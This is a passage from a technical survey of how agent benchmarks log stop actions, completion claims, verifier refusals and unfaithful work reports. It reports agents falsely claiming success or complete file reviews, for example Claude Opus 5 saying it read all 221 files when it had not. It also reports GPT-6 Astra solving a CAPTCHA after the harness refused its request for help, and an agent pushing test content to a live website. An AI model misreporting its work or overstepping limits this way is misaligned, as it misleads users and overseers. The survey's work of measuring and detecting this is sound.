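Another weakness is that the models made these forecasts after their runs, so they show how a model judged a finished log rather than what the agent believed when it submitted. To get closer to that belief, Cole and colleagues had Opus 5.5 search every log for the agent's own estimate of its score. It found one in 89% of runs, and these estimates were 25 points too high on average.

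However, the "estimates" came from different sources. If the agent had stated what score it expected, Opus recorded that. Otherwise Opus used the result of the agent's last check or, if there was none, the agent's last score on the provided cases. Scores on the provided cases are measurements, not predictions about the hidden cases, so the 25 points partly reflect the gap between the two sets. Asking the agent to forecast its hidden-case score with its final submission would avoid both problems.

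Forecasts are useful on pass/fail tasks too, because they give more information than a report of "done" or "failed". If the log includes the agent's forecast, a researcher can later apply any of the penalties described earlier. A benchmark could also score the forecast itself with a penalty of (f − Y)², where f is the forecast probability of success and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This penalty is lowest on average when the agent reports its true belief.

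An agent can also forecast its success without taking a stop action. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent rates its confidence that the whole run will succeed from 0 to 100 with every action. A run that reaches its limit would therefore still contain the agent's last estimate. The set-up replaces missing or malformed numbers with 50%, so anyone using such logs to study the agent's beliefs would need to separate these defaults from real estimates of 50%.

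*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) collected estimates of success at different stages of coding tasks and also found them too high. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all overestimated their chances, succeeding on 35%, 22% and 27% of tasks. In the paper's opening example, one agent puts the chance of success at 72% before any code is written, and another, watching the work halfway through, puts it at 78%.

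### A company that has to run for 500 days

A benchmark with no stop action can also include forecasts. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days, and only bankruptcy could end a run early. Each agent started with $1 million and no customers, and its score was its cash at the end.

The best runs of the three strongest models all lasted the full 500 days, but they ended very differently.

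| Model | Final cash in its best run | What happened to its customers | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | It still had customers in the final week | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | It had none by day 420 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | It had none from partway through the run | 1 of 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's company spent its last 80 days or so without customers. This may have been sensible, because money spent attracting customers near the end might not be recovered before day 500. Opus 4.8's company lost its customers much earlier. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu say the model became more passive once it had built up a cash reserve.

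An agent in that position could have decided that its work was done, given up, or tried and failed to win customers back. The final balance doesn't distinguish between these, and the agent had no stop action it could use to declare any of them. Someone would have to read its notes and actions to find out which happened.

A fixed horizon doesn't guarantee that every agent gets the same amount of time, either. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, so its decisions ended those runs early even though it hadn't chosen to stop.

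The benchmark requires the agent to predict each week how much cash the company will have four weeks later. In the first four weeks, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made much smaller errors than three weaker models. The published comparison covers only those early weeks, so it doesn't show what Opus expected after its customers had left. A cash forecast also isn't quite a claim of success, because an agent can correctly predict that its company is about to fail.

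In *Vending-Bench*, an older business simulation (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early only if the agent couldn't pay a $2 daily fee for ten days in a row, so an agent couldn't end it by deciding to stop. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its stock had arrived when it hadn't, failed to fill the machine and sent an email announcing that the business was closing.

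The simulation carried on and kept charging the fee. The model, acting as if it had shut the business down, then tried to contact the FBI. Whenever it stopped using tools, the harness prompted it to continue. With a stop action, this run might have ended in a failure report that gave the wrong cause, since the model cited a "system failure" rather than its own mistake about the delivery.

Backlund and Petersson also measured when each model stopped making sales. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales ended 82% of the way through a run, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's after only 13%. These figures reveal some of what a fixed budget hides, because they show when an agent's useful work ended while the run continued. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, every run in the newer version lasts a full simulated year, and the headline score is the final bank balance. That score doesn't show when sales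 stopped.

*AhaBench* (2026) simulates a business for 365 days, but the harness ends a run early after 20 days without a successful order. An early ending is weak evidence of what an agent believes, as tests with simple scripts show. The scripts had no beliefs about whether their work was finished, yet one triggered the rule after about 101 days, with an average profit of $1,365, while another lasted the whole year and lost $257.

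### What each design measures

The four designs differ in whether the agent can end the run and in what they keep of its beliefs.

| Design | Can the agent end the run? | Could a low score come from stopping early? | What records the agent's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, BasicAgent | Yes | Yes | Closing message and README, not scored for accuracy |
| PaperBench, IterativeAgent | No | No | README, not scored for accuracy |
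| OWE-Bench | Yes, before a time limit | Yes | Forecast made after the run |
| CEO-Bench | No, except by going bankrupt | Not directly, but the agent can become inactive | Weekly cash forecast |

A fixed budget measures what an agent can produce in a given time with a given harness. IterativeAgent's results, for example, show how far o1 got in 12 hours when it couldn't end its run early, but not whether it would have stopped at the right time.

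Letting the agent end the run adds its choice of when to stop, but mixes that choice with its ability. Separating them requires running the same agent both ways, with the same prompts and time limit. The difference in score would then be the cost of the agent's own stopping decisions. PaperBench came close to this comparison, but the change of prompts spoiled it. Cole and colleagues varied the deadline instead, which shows how the choice responds to time pressure, but not what Opus would have done if forced to use the quarter of its time that it normally left. (On two tasks, giving finished work to a new run for another hour added only half a point on average.)

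Stopping earlier could even improve an agent's score, because an agent that has to continue can spoil good work. In OWE-Bench, an agent's last submission scored on average 1.7 points lower than its best submission in the same run. Some agents on the aircraft task kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

Measuring what an agent believes about its result requires a statement from the agent, because neither its score nor when it stops measures that belief. A forecast is the most flexible kind of statement because it works whether or not the benchmark has a stop action or a pass mark. If a fixed-budget run scores 20%, for example, a logged forecast shows whether the agent expected 20% or 80%.

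## What happens when a checker can refuse the stop?

A harness can also treat the stop action as a request that a checker may refuse. Refusing a stop often raises the verified success rate, because the agent gets another chance to fix its mistakes. It also makes false completion claims harder to see, because a run that contains a false claim can still end as a success.

### Navigation agents with more than one stop

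In *Communicative Learning with Natural Gestures for Embodied Navigation Agents with Human-in-the-Scene*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to find household objects. A robot succeeded if it stopped within 1.5 m of the object with the object in view. A wrong stop didn't end the run, so the robot could keep looking for up to 100 steps. The table shows how success depended on the number of stops allowed.

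| Stops allowed | No human help | A person gestures when the robot faces away from the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 42.4% |
| Unlimited | 40.4% | 68.7% |

Without human help, allowing three stops instead of one doubled the success rate. Allowing unlimited stops doubled it again, but more than half of those successes came after at least three wrong stops.

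The training encouraged robots to stop freely. A success earned 1 point and a wrong stop lost only 0.01, so by the threshold formula given earlier, stopping was worthwhile whenever the probability of success was above about 1%. A robot trained with only one stop per run would probably have been more careful, and may have done better than 8.9%.

*Structured Exploration Through Instruction Enhancement for Object Navigation* (Hutsebaut-Buysse, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) puts a checker between the agent and the stop action. The agent has a "query" action in place of DONE. When the agent uses it, a separately trained model compares the camera image with the instruction, such as "Find the red ball". DONE follows only if this model indicates that the agent has arrived.

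In unfamiliar floor plans with several objects, the agent succeeded in 15% of runs with an ordinary DONE and 40% with the checker. It succeeded in 67% when wrong DONE actions, identified using the correct answer from the simulator, didn't end the run. The checker therefore achieved about half the gain of a perfect one. The checker often made mistakes when the object was barely visible.

*Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* used a similar design, in which the agent could stop only when both the navigation model and a separate judge were confident. It reports a 9.3% gain in success rate.

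### Asking the same model again

For software tasks, the simplest check is to ask the agent whether it is sure. Terminus-2 is the standard agent for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Terminus-2 must set "task_complete" to true in two consecutive turns before the run ends, a rule meant to reduce premature stops.

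*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of several such checks. It tested seven models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from SWE-bench. Without any check, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| What happens when the agent first tries to stop | Terminal-Bench, change in points | SWE-bench Verified, change in points |
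|---|---|---|
| The harness asks it to reread its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| The harness asks it to run its work and check the output | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| The harness tells it that the task is not complete | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| A separate model reviews the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The third message cites an automated check that never took place. The harness sent it to every agent that tried to stop, whether or not the work was correct, and accepted the agent's next attempt to stop. The message still helped on average, though its effect on Terminal-Bench ranged from −2.4 to +10.7 points depending on the model. Runs with this kind of refusal cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as usual.

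These refusals can't be used to count false claims. The models solved 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks without any check, so roughly half of the refusals there probably came after correct work.

Asking the agent to check again also does little if it repeats the same flawed test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined runs by Kimi K3 in a harness that prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes. The harness sent this prompt on 54 of 63 tasks, but the prompt didn't determine the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that the researchers read.

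Kimi failed 45 of the 63 tasks, and 35 of those runs ended with a final report. All 35 reports falsely stated that every requirement had been verified. The harness had asked the agent to recheck on all but nine tasks, so at least 26 of these false claims came from runs that included the request.

In one of the 35, the agent had to design a simulated games console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It built its own test, which compared two different frames and found no difference. When asked to recheck, it used the same test for seven more turns and again reported a perfect match. The verifier found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

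### A separate reviewer

A reviewer that starts fresh may test something the agent overlooked. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the reviewer was a cheaper model that received the task and the agent's changes, and in some versions the full log of the run. It could run its own checks but not alter the work. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern to find dates on lines that also contained an internet address. The reviewer tried a line where the date came before the address and found that the pattern missed the date. The agent then corrected the pattern and passed.

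Reviews added at most 25% to the cost of a run, partly because the reviewer was cheap to run. In the standard version, if the reviewer objected, the harness accepted the agent's next submission without a second review, so the run could still end with a false claim. Allowing up to four rounds of review raised success on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 66.1%.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer on the 108 computer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The reviewer received the instruction and the computer's state, but not the agent's account of its work, and could send the agent back to work up to three times. In one case, it detected that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events. The success rate was 26.9% with the reviewer and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks.

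The reviewer sent the agent back on 28 tasks, and six of those succeeded. But of the 96 tasks the reviewer finally approved, 68 (71%) were not fully correct. Many of the errors were wrong values rather than missing or misplaced files. If the reviewer read the same sources the same way as the agent, it got the same wrong answer.

### Tests and rules

Anthropic's *hooks guide* for Claude Code, its coding agent, explains how users can add a "Stop hook", a check that runs whenever the agent finishes responding. The hook can run a script, ask a model for a yes-or-no verdict, or start a second agent. In one example, the second agent verifies that the tests pass, and whether they pass doesn't depend on a model's opinion. If the check fails, the hook blocks the stop, and the agent receives the reason and keeps working. Because these hooks also run after ordinary responses, a blocked stop doesn't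 always mean that the agent claimed to have finished the task.

If the agent can see and run the tests itself, a refusal gives it no information that it couldn't have got by running them. But the tests can pass when the task isn't done. The coding agent described earlier, which pushed its changes to the wrong place, would have passed this kind of check.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a stricter set of rules on artificial data-lookup tasks. To finish, the agent had to name the recorded tool result behind each part of its answer. A program checked that the result existed and covered the right subject and dates, and repeated any calculation. If something was wrong, the program returned a code identifying the problem, such as a missing part of the answer.

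| | Ordinary controller | Language model that reads the whole log | Liu's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early, without support (of 66 runs that started incomplete) | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| Refused to accept finished work (of 66 runs that started complete) | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Finished with a supported answer (of all 132 runs) | 92 | 64 | 97 |

The rules prevented every premature stop but added only five supported answers, so most of the runs they kept from stopping still didn't succeed. The rules are still useful because an unfinished run is less misleading than a wrong answer presented as complete. They needed a correct list of requirements for each task, which a benchmark designer can write but an ordinary user may not have.

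### Several attempts at the real check

The strongest checker available is the benchmark's own verifier. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes an agent that finishes by calling a submit tool. The harness can score the submission immediately and let the agent try again if it is wrong. Inspect allows one attempt by default, but Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a set of security challenges that runs on Inspect, allows three incorrect submissions by default.

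A benchmark can easily allow the wrong number of submission attempts. Until a fix in May 2026, Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* mistakenly used each challenge's turn limit as its limit on submissions. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* had a similar error involving its message limit. Readers couldn't have detected either error from the success rates.

### Three submissions, one success

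Suppose the online shop from earlier lets its agent submit three times. The agent first overlooks the error from the refund tool and reports that the customer has her €38. The verifier refuses the stop because the order's status is still "returned". The agent gets the manager's approval but refunds €83 by mistake and again reports success. After a second refusal it corrects the amount, submits a third time and passes.

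The verified success rate counts this run as one success because it eventually passed, but the log contains two completion claims that were false when the agent made them. In a real shop with no verifier, the first claim would have gone to the customer and the agent would have stopped there.

Retries can change both numbers a lot. Suppose each submission has a 40% chance of being right, the agent learns nothing from refusals, and it claims completion with every submission. With up to k submissions, the success rate is 1 − 0.6ᵏ.

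| Per 1,000 runs | One submission | Up to three submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 400 | 784 |
| Failed runs that end with a false claim | 600 | 216 |
| All false claims | 600 | 1,176 |

When a checker can refuse the stop, the agent's success rate nearly doubles, even though the agent is no better at the task or at judging its work. F, the share of runs that fail and include a false claim, drops from 60% to 21.6%, but the number of false claims almost doubles. Of the 1,176 false claims, 528 are in runs that count as successes, so nobody will find them unless the log records every refused stop.

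Reporting the success rate at first submission alongside the final success rate, as Wu and colleagues did for their robots, would show much of this difference. In the example, the two rates would be 40% and 78.4%.

### What refusals give away

Even without an explanation, a refusal from the verifier gives the agent information about a hidden check. The first refusal alerts the shop's agent to a problem with the refund, so its next report no longer shows whether it could have found the problem without help. The simulated customers in τ²-bench's telecom tasks can give a similar hint by saying that the phone still doesn't work.

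A detailed reason for refusing the stop reveals more to the agent. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) offers a sensible rule for task instructions that could also apply to refusals. The instructions name every file path, port and account that the checks rely on, but not the key fixes, so the agent knows what will be checked without being told how to pass.

Retries also allow guessing. An agent with two attempts at a yes-or-no question can always pass. Three attempts help much less in a security challenge where the answer is a long hidden string. If wrong submissions carry no penalty, though, it makes sense to submit even when success is unlikely, to get the verifier's feedback.

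A weak checker may accept the agent's first attempt. *Bounded Loops* describes a gate that an empty file would satisfy, so it would approve the work even if someone had deleted the work's contents. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* guards against this by asking for checks that fail on the starting state and when a key step is missing.

A checker that can refuse the stop shouldn't also fix the work. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) points out that if a checker silently repaired a faulty patch and then approved it, readers of the log could no longer tell checking from repair.

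Refusals can also make a good result worse. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that, when asked to recheck its work, published test content to a live website's code branches and left it there. The agent failed the task, which it had passed in a run without the request.

A harness that refuses every stop before the task is finished will also refuse honest reports of failure. *Finding the Right Fit* describes a web task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of the harnesses ended the run there, with a score of 0.

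The third harness twice told the agent to continue working. The agent then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task, for a score of 1. Its request for help had been reasonable, and the refusals led it to succeed in a way that many website owners would object to. *Finding the Right Fit* recommends giving agents a way to report that a step needs a person, and having the harness accept that report.

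## When does a logged stop mislead?

Earlier sections treated the number of failed runs that an agent ended itself as an upper limit on its false completion claims. That number includes runs in which the agent stopped to admit failure, and it can include runs in which the verifier rejected correct work. It leaves out false statements in runs that passed.

### Stopping because the agent is stuck

If the only stop action is called task_complete, a coding agent that can't do the task is in the same position as the navigation agents that had no way to give up.

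In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents behave when they get stuck. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, starts from 102 software repairs and adds one of twelve kinds of fault at a time. In one, the agent has to fix a bug in a folder that only the system administrator can change. Six kinds are lasting and need outside help. Three stop the agent from testing its repair, two clear up if the agent tries again, and in the last, the reported bug is already gone. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

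In ImpasseBench, the agent can set the "verified" field of task_complete to false and explain why. The table shows how runs with the six lasting faults ended when task_complete was the only stop action. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Agent ended the run | Ended with verified=false | Ended with verified=true or no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 99.4% | 96.5% | 2.9% |
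| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.4% | 66.3% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.2% | 29.1% | 22.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.6% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| All eight models | 66.5% | 51.1% | 15.4% |

Nearly all of these runs must have failed. In a follow-up experiment with five of the six faults, no run passed before a script removed the fault. (The sixth, a missing software package, sometimes still allowed a repair, but it accounts for only 6% of the runs in the table.)

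Counting every failed stop as a false claim would give a rate of about 66%, although in most of those runs the agent had set the flag to false. It would also make the two Qwen models look equal, even though the larger one left out the warning about eleven times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 would look best, but only because it ran out of steps in 90% of runs.

### What another way out changes

Chen, Zhao and colleagues then repeated the runs with an extra tool, escalate_to_human, which ends the run and files a request for help. The agent has to describe the problem, what it tried and what it needs. Limit endings under the lasting faults fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. (These figures leave out the few pairs of runs in which the agent hadn't seen enough evidence of the fault both times.)

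Agents could already end a run honestly without the new tool, so gaining a way to stop can't fully explain the change. The tool also came with instructions to use it for problems the agent couldn't fix, and some models may have needed to be told that asking for help was acceptable. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the tool.

The number of runs that end at a limit depends partly on which exits the harness offers. The published rates imply that stops with verified=true or no flag fell from 15.4% of runs in the first version to about 7%. A log from the first version would therefore make the same models look more likely to keep going until they hit a limit, and more likely to make false claims.

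An agent can be honest about stopping and still stop too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent made no false claim, but it asked for help and submitted no repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. All ten runs failed.

### The ending and the report can disagree

The flag verified=false means that tests haven't confirmed the repair, which isn't quite an admission of failure. An agent that never managed to change the file could set the flag and still write that it had fixed the bug.

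ImpasseBench scores the ending and the report separately. The ending score depends on whether the agent used a suitable stop action, which for a lasting fault is task_complete with verified=false or, if available, the request for help. The report score depends on whether the agent's text names the fault and repeats some evidence of it from the run, such as an error message.

Without the extra tool, Qwen3-Coder 30B ended suitably in 96.5% of runs with lasting faults but passed the report check in only 70.9%. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the report check in 89.1% of these runs but ended suitably in only 81.0%. In at least 8% of its runs, Terra named the fault in its text but didn't set verified=false, so software that read only the flag would have missed the warning.

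The report check matches words, so it can reject an accurate report with unexpected wording, and a report that passes may contain other false statements.

It is also unclear what "verified" should cover. When the agent couldn't read the project's own tests, only 12.1% of runs ended with verified=false. Some agents may have tested the repair with scripts they wrote and reasonably considered that enough.

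Agents set verified=true 5,674 times across the runs with lasting or testing faults, the runs where the bug was already gone, and the runs without faults. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found evidence supporting 37 of those flags and contradicting 17. They left the other 5,620 unresolved, so the share of false flags could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.4%.

### Correct work that the verifier rejects

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures. In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had done the task correctly but the checker had rejected its work. Another seven came from broken tasks, so 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were unreliable.

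Grading correct work as a failure matters most for honest agents. Agents X and Y from the earlier example each failed 120 of 200 tasks, with 110 false completion claims for X and 10 for Y. If 10.7% of those failures were correct work, about 13 of each agent's runs should have passed. Agents usually claim completion when they have done the work, so most of those 13 runs would include a claim. Agent X would still have at least 97 false claims, but all 10 of the claims counted as false for Agent Y could be true.

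OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a test can reject a correct repair. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function will fail, and its report that the tool now reads type hints will count as a false completion claim.

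OpenAI reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't give, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it didn't mention. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these shares don't apply to the whole benchmark. But false claims are also counted from failed tasks, so such flaws are particularly likely to distort the count.

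Researchers can mistake a verifier defect for a model failure. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 verifier defects found while building a set of coding tasks. Twenty-four of the defects made the verifier reject correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

### How much do verifier errors inflate the count?

Let c be the share of runs in which the work is correct, and r the share of those correct runs that the verifier rejects. Let a be the share of incorrect runs in which the agent claims completion. If the agent always claims completion after correct work, and the verifier never accepts incorrect work, then

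counted false claims, as a share of all runs = a(1 − c) + rc

The first term covers the claims that were actually false, and the second covers the true claims that the verifier rejected. The table shows the effect for 1,000 runs when the verifier rejects 10% of correct work and the agent claims completion in half of its incorrect runs.

| Runs with correct work | Real false claims | True claims rejected | Counted false claims | Inflation |
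|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 20 | 420 | 5% |
| 500 | 250 | 50 | 300 | 20% |
| 900 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 180% |

The verifier is equally strict in all three rows, but its errors distort the count of false claims far more when the agent is good at the task. In the last row, most of the claims counted as false are true. A benchmark that leading agents have nearly solved therefore gives an unreliable count of false claims unless someone checks the failures by hand.

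Verifiers can also be too lenient, which hides false claims. If the verifier accepts a share ℓ of incorrect work, and the agent is as likely to claim completion in those runs as in other incorrect ones, the formula becomes

a(1 − c)(1 − ℓ) + rc

With ℓ at 10%, the count in the middle row falls from 300 to 275. This is closer to the true figure of 250, but it includes 50 true claims and leaves out 25 false ones, so a total can look about right even when it counts many of the wrong runs.

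It isn't clear whether verifiers are more often too lenient or too strict. *Veritas* (2026) examined the verifiers of six benchmarks and found more that were too lenient, though it also found many that were too strict. On MCP-Atlas, where a model grades the answers, the grader rejected a correct answer that was worded differently on 47 of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete work pass.

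These last figures are shares of tasks, so they can't be used directly in the formula. An overly strict test may still accept most correct solutions. To find r, someone has to review runs with correct work and count how many the verifier rejected. The 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found is a share of failures, so it isn't r either, but it can directly correct a count of failed runs, as in the example of Agents X and Y.

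### False claims about how the work was done

Even a perfect verifier would miss some false statements, because agents also describe how they worked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench to test these descriptions. Agents review a collection of files, such as a company's payment software or a set of mathematical proofs, and write a short report for someone who has to act on it.

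The researchers then compared each report with the log. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. All the files fit in the eight proprietary models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so lack of space doesn't explain why those models skipped some.

Twelve models made 1,140 runs, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file unopened. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% claimed a complete review and 27.5% didn't mention the unopened files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so the reports can be compared with the quality of the reviews.

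| What the agent did and reported | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, but they still found 42% of the defects. A verifier that checked only for the defects they found would pass the review along with its false claim. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found three of the four planted defects and wrote that it had read all 221 files, "not a sample". It had never opened 46 of them, including the one containing the fourth defect.

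Agents that admitted leaving files unopened missed the most defects, so a score based on defects alone would rank the honest reports last. Differences between scenarios, rather than honesty, probably explain this, because the proof review had more admissions than the other scenarios and its defects were harder to find. The 1.8 figure has a similar weakness, because it combines different scenarios and models without adjusting for the mix.

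Some misleading reports contain no false sentence. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent. OverclaimBench counts this as an omission rather than a false claim, though a hurried reader might not notice the difference.

A language model sorted the reports into these categories. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same answer every time for 91% of the runs. The labels were therefore consistent, though not necessarily correct.

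The rates also shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. The researchers designed large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also tried out the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

In a second experiment, six models had to either delegate part of the review to other agents or do it all themselves. Delegating cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but misleading reports as a share of all runs fell from about 46% to about 31%. So whether delegation improved reporting depends on the denominator, as it did for false completion claims.

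### Reports in everyday coding

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* studied conversations between developers and agents working on public software projects, whereas OverclaimBench used purpose-built tasks. Of 435 sampled work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's evidence, and 100 of those contained more than one.

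To see what agents got wrong, the researchers used a different set of conversations, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. (A claim could belong to more than one.)

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating success | 69.3% | The agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said it should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it |
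| Misreporting observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without evidence that isolated it |
| Attributing evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent said a new fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

A good verifier could catch many of the claims in the largest category, for example by starting the plugin in the real program. It would be less likely to catch the wrong total, since all four files existed, or the explanation for the missing sound. A run can therefore pass every test and still leave the developer with a false belief that causes trouble later.

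The 37.2% estimates how often reports contained a problem, whereas the categories come from a separate sample of problems that users noticed and agents admitted. The table may therefore understate errors that are harder to notice, such as wrong explanations. The 37.2% is a share of reports, not of failed tasks, and it includes claims that were only unsupported, so it isn't a rate of false completion claims.

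The researchers also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector uses GPT-6 Astra, which found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector's results are much more promising than those of the judges Advani tested, although it used a newer model on a different task.

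### Does a compulsory status create false claims?

Requiring every agent to fill in a status field would record more claims, but an agent might not have made those claims unprompted. The same is true of VIGIL's compulsory report and AppWorld's automatic "success" entries.

Suppose 100 of a shop's refund runs fail. When the agents can write freely, 30 say that the refund went through, 20 say that it didn't, and 50 say only "Thank you for contacting us." The shop then adds a required field with the options "success" and "failed", and false success claims rise from 30 to 80.

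Those 50 agents may have already believed what they reported, or the field may have pushed agents with no clear belief into making a claim. The total of 80 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but adding a third option, "not sure", would help. If most of the 50 chose it, the two-option field probably created many of the extra claims. If they still chose "success", they probably believed it or treated it as the default.

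Comparing these runs with runs that passed would help show whether agents choose "success" because they believe the refund went through or just out of habit. If they choose it just as often when the refund failed as when it went through, the shop can't learn anything about the outcome from the field. If they choose it much more often after real refunds, the field is useful even though some of the claims are false.

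A fair comparison needs the same work in every version, so researchers could copy each run just before its final report and vary what they ask of each copy: nothing, a free message, a choice of two statuses, or a choice of three. Any difference in the claims beyond chance would then come from the request. They would also need some full runs in which the agent is told at the start that a report is due, because that might lead it to check its work more carefully.

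*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes a similar test for the systems that score reports. The test would pair the same work with an overstated report, an accurate one and an overly cautious one. The cautious report matters because an agent could avoid every false claim by saying almost nothing, and that should not earn a good score.

Neither ImpasseBench nor OverclaimBench made the full comparison. Every OverclaimBench prompt asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review, so some claims of a complete review may be answers to that request. Without it, agents might make fewer explicit false claims but more omissions, which would leave the reader no better informed.

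ImpasseBench suggests that the available exits affect what agents claim, because stops without the warning became less common once agents could ask for help. But 27 of the 264 pairs of runs with a missing software package went the other way, changing from verified=false to verified=true when the tool was available. Nine of the pairs that no longer ended suitably were GPT-5.6 Terra's, and in eight of those its text still mentioned the missing package. Each model tried each version of a task only once, so some of these changes may be chance.

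How much this matters depends on what the count is for. A customer who reads a false "refund successful" message is misled whether the agent volunteered it or a form required it, so the shop should count false claims with the form it actually uses. Someone comparing two models' honesty should give both the same form, with a "not sure" option, or the comparison may partly measure how each model reacts to being forced to choose.

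## What would a run have to log for false claims to be counted?

For false completion claims to be counted, a log has to include both the agent's claim and the verifier's verdict. It also has to show whether the agent or the harness ended the run, because some harnesses write a stop action when the run reaches its limit. The table shows a minimal log entry for an invented run by the shop's refund agent.

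| Field | Entry for this run | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Who ended the run | The agent | Whether this was a stop or a limit ending |
| Reason | Stop action at step 12 | Which action, limit or fault ended the run |
| Stop action and status | finish, with status "success" | The claim in a form that software can count |
| Final message | "Your refund of €38 is on its way." | The claim as the customer reads it |
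| Verifier's verdict at the stop | Fail: the order's status is still "returned" | Whether the claim was true |
| Budget left | 18 of 30 steps | Whether the agent had room to check or continue |

The reason a run ended needs its own field because a "limit" can cover different endings. ImpasseBench, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, uses one label for runs that exhaust their 80 steps and runs that end after three text-only replies in a row. An agent that wrote "the bug is fixed" three times without calling task_complete would get the same label as one that ran out of steps. VIGIL separates running out of steps from making too many invalid actions.

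Sometimes a run fails through no fault of the agent. Shi and colleagues reviewed four tasks from GAIA2, one of the benchmarks they had converted to their common harness. The converted version never triggered the events the verifier required, so every run timed out whatever the agent did.

The log should also keep the agent's exact words. Chen and colleagues explain that VIGIL converts each reported status to one of eight values, including "unsafe" and "invalid", before scoring it. Keeping the original wording lets other researchers check that conversion. If the agent saves its report to a file, the log should include that file too. The judge in OverclaimBench read both the final reply and the saved report.

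### What would explain the false claim?

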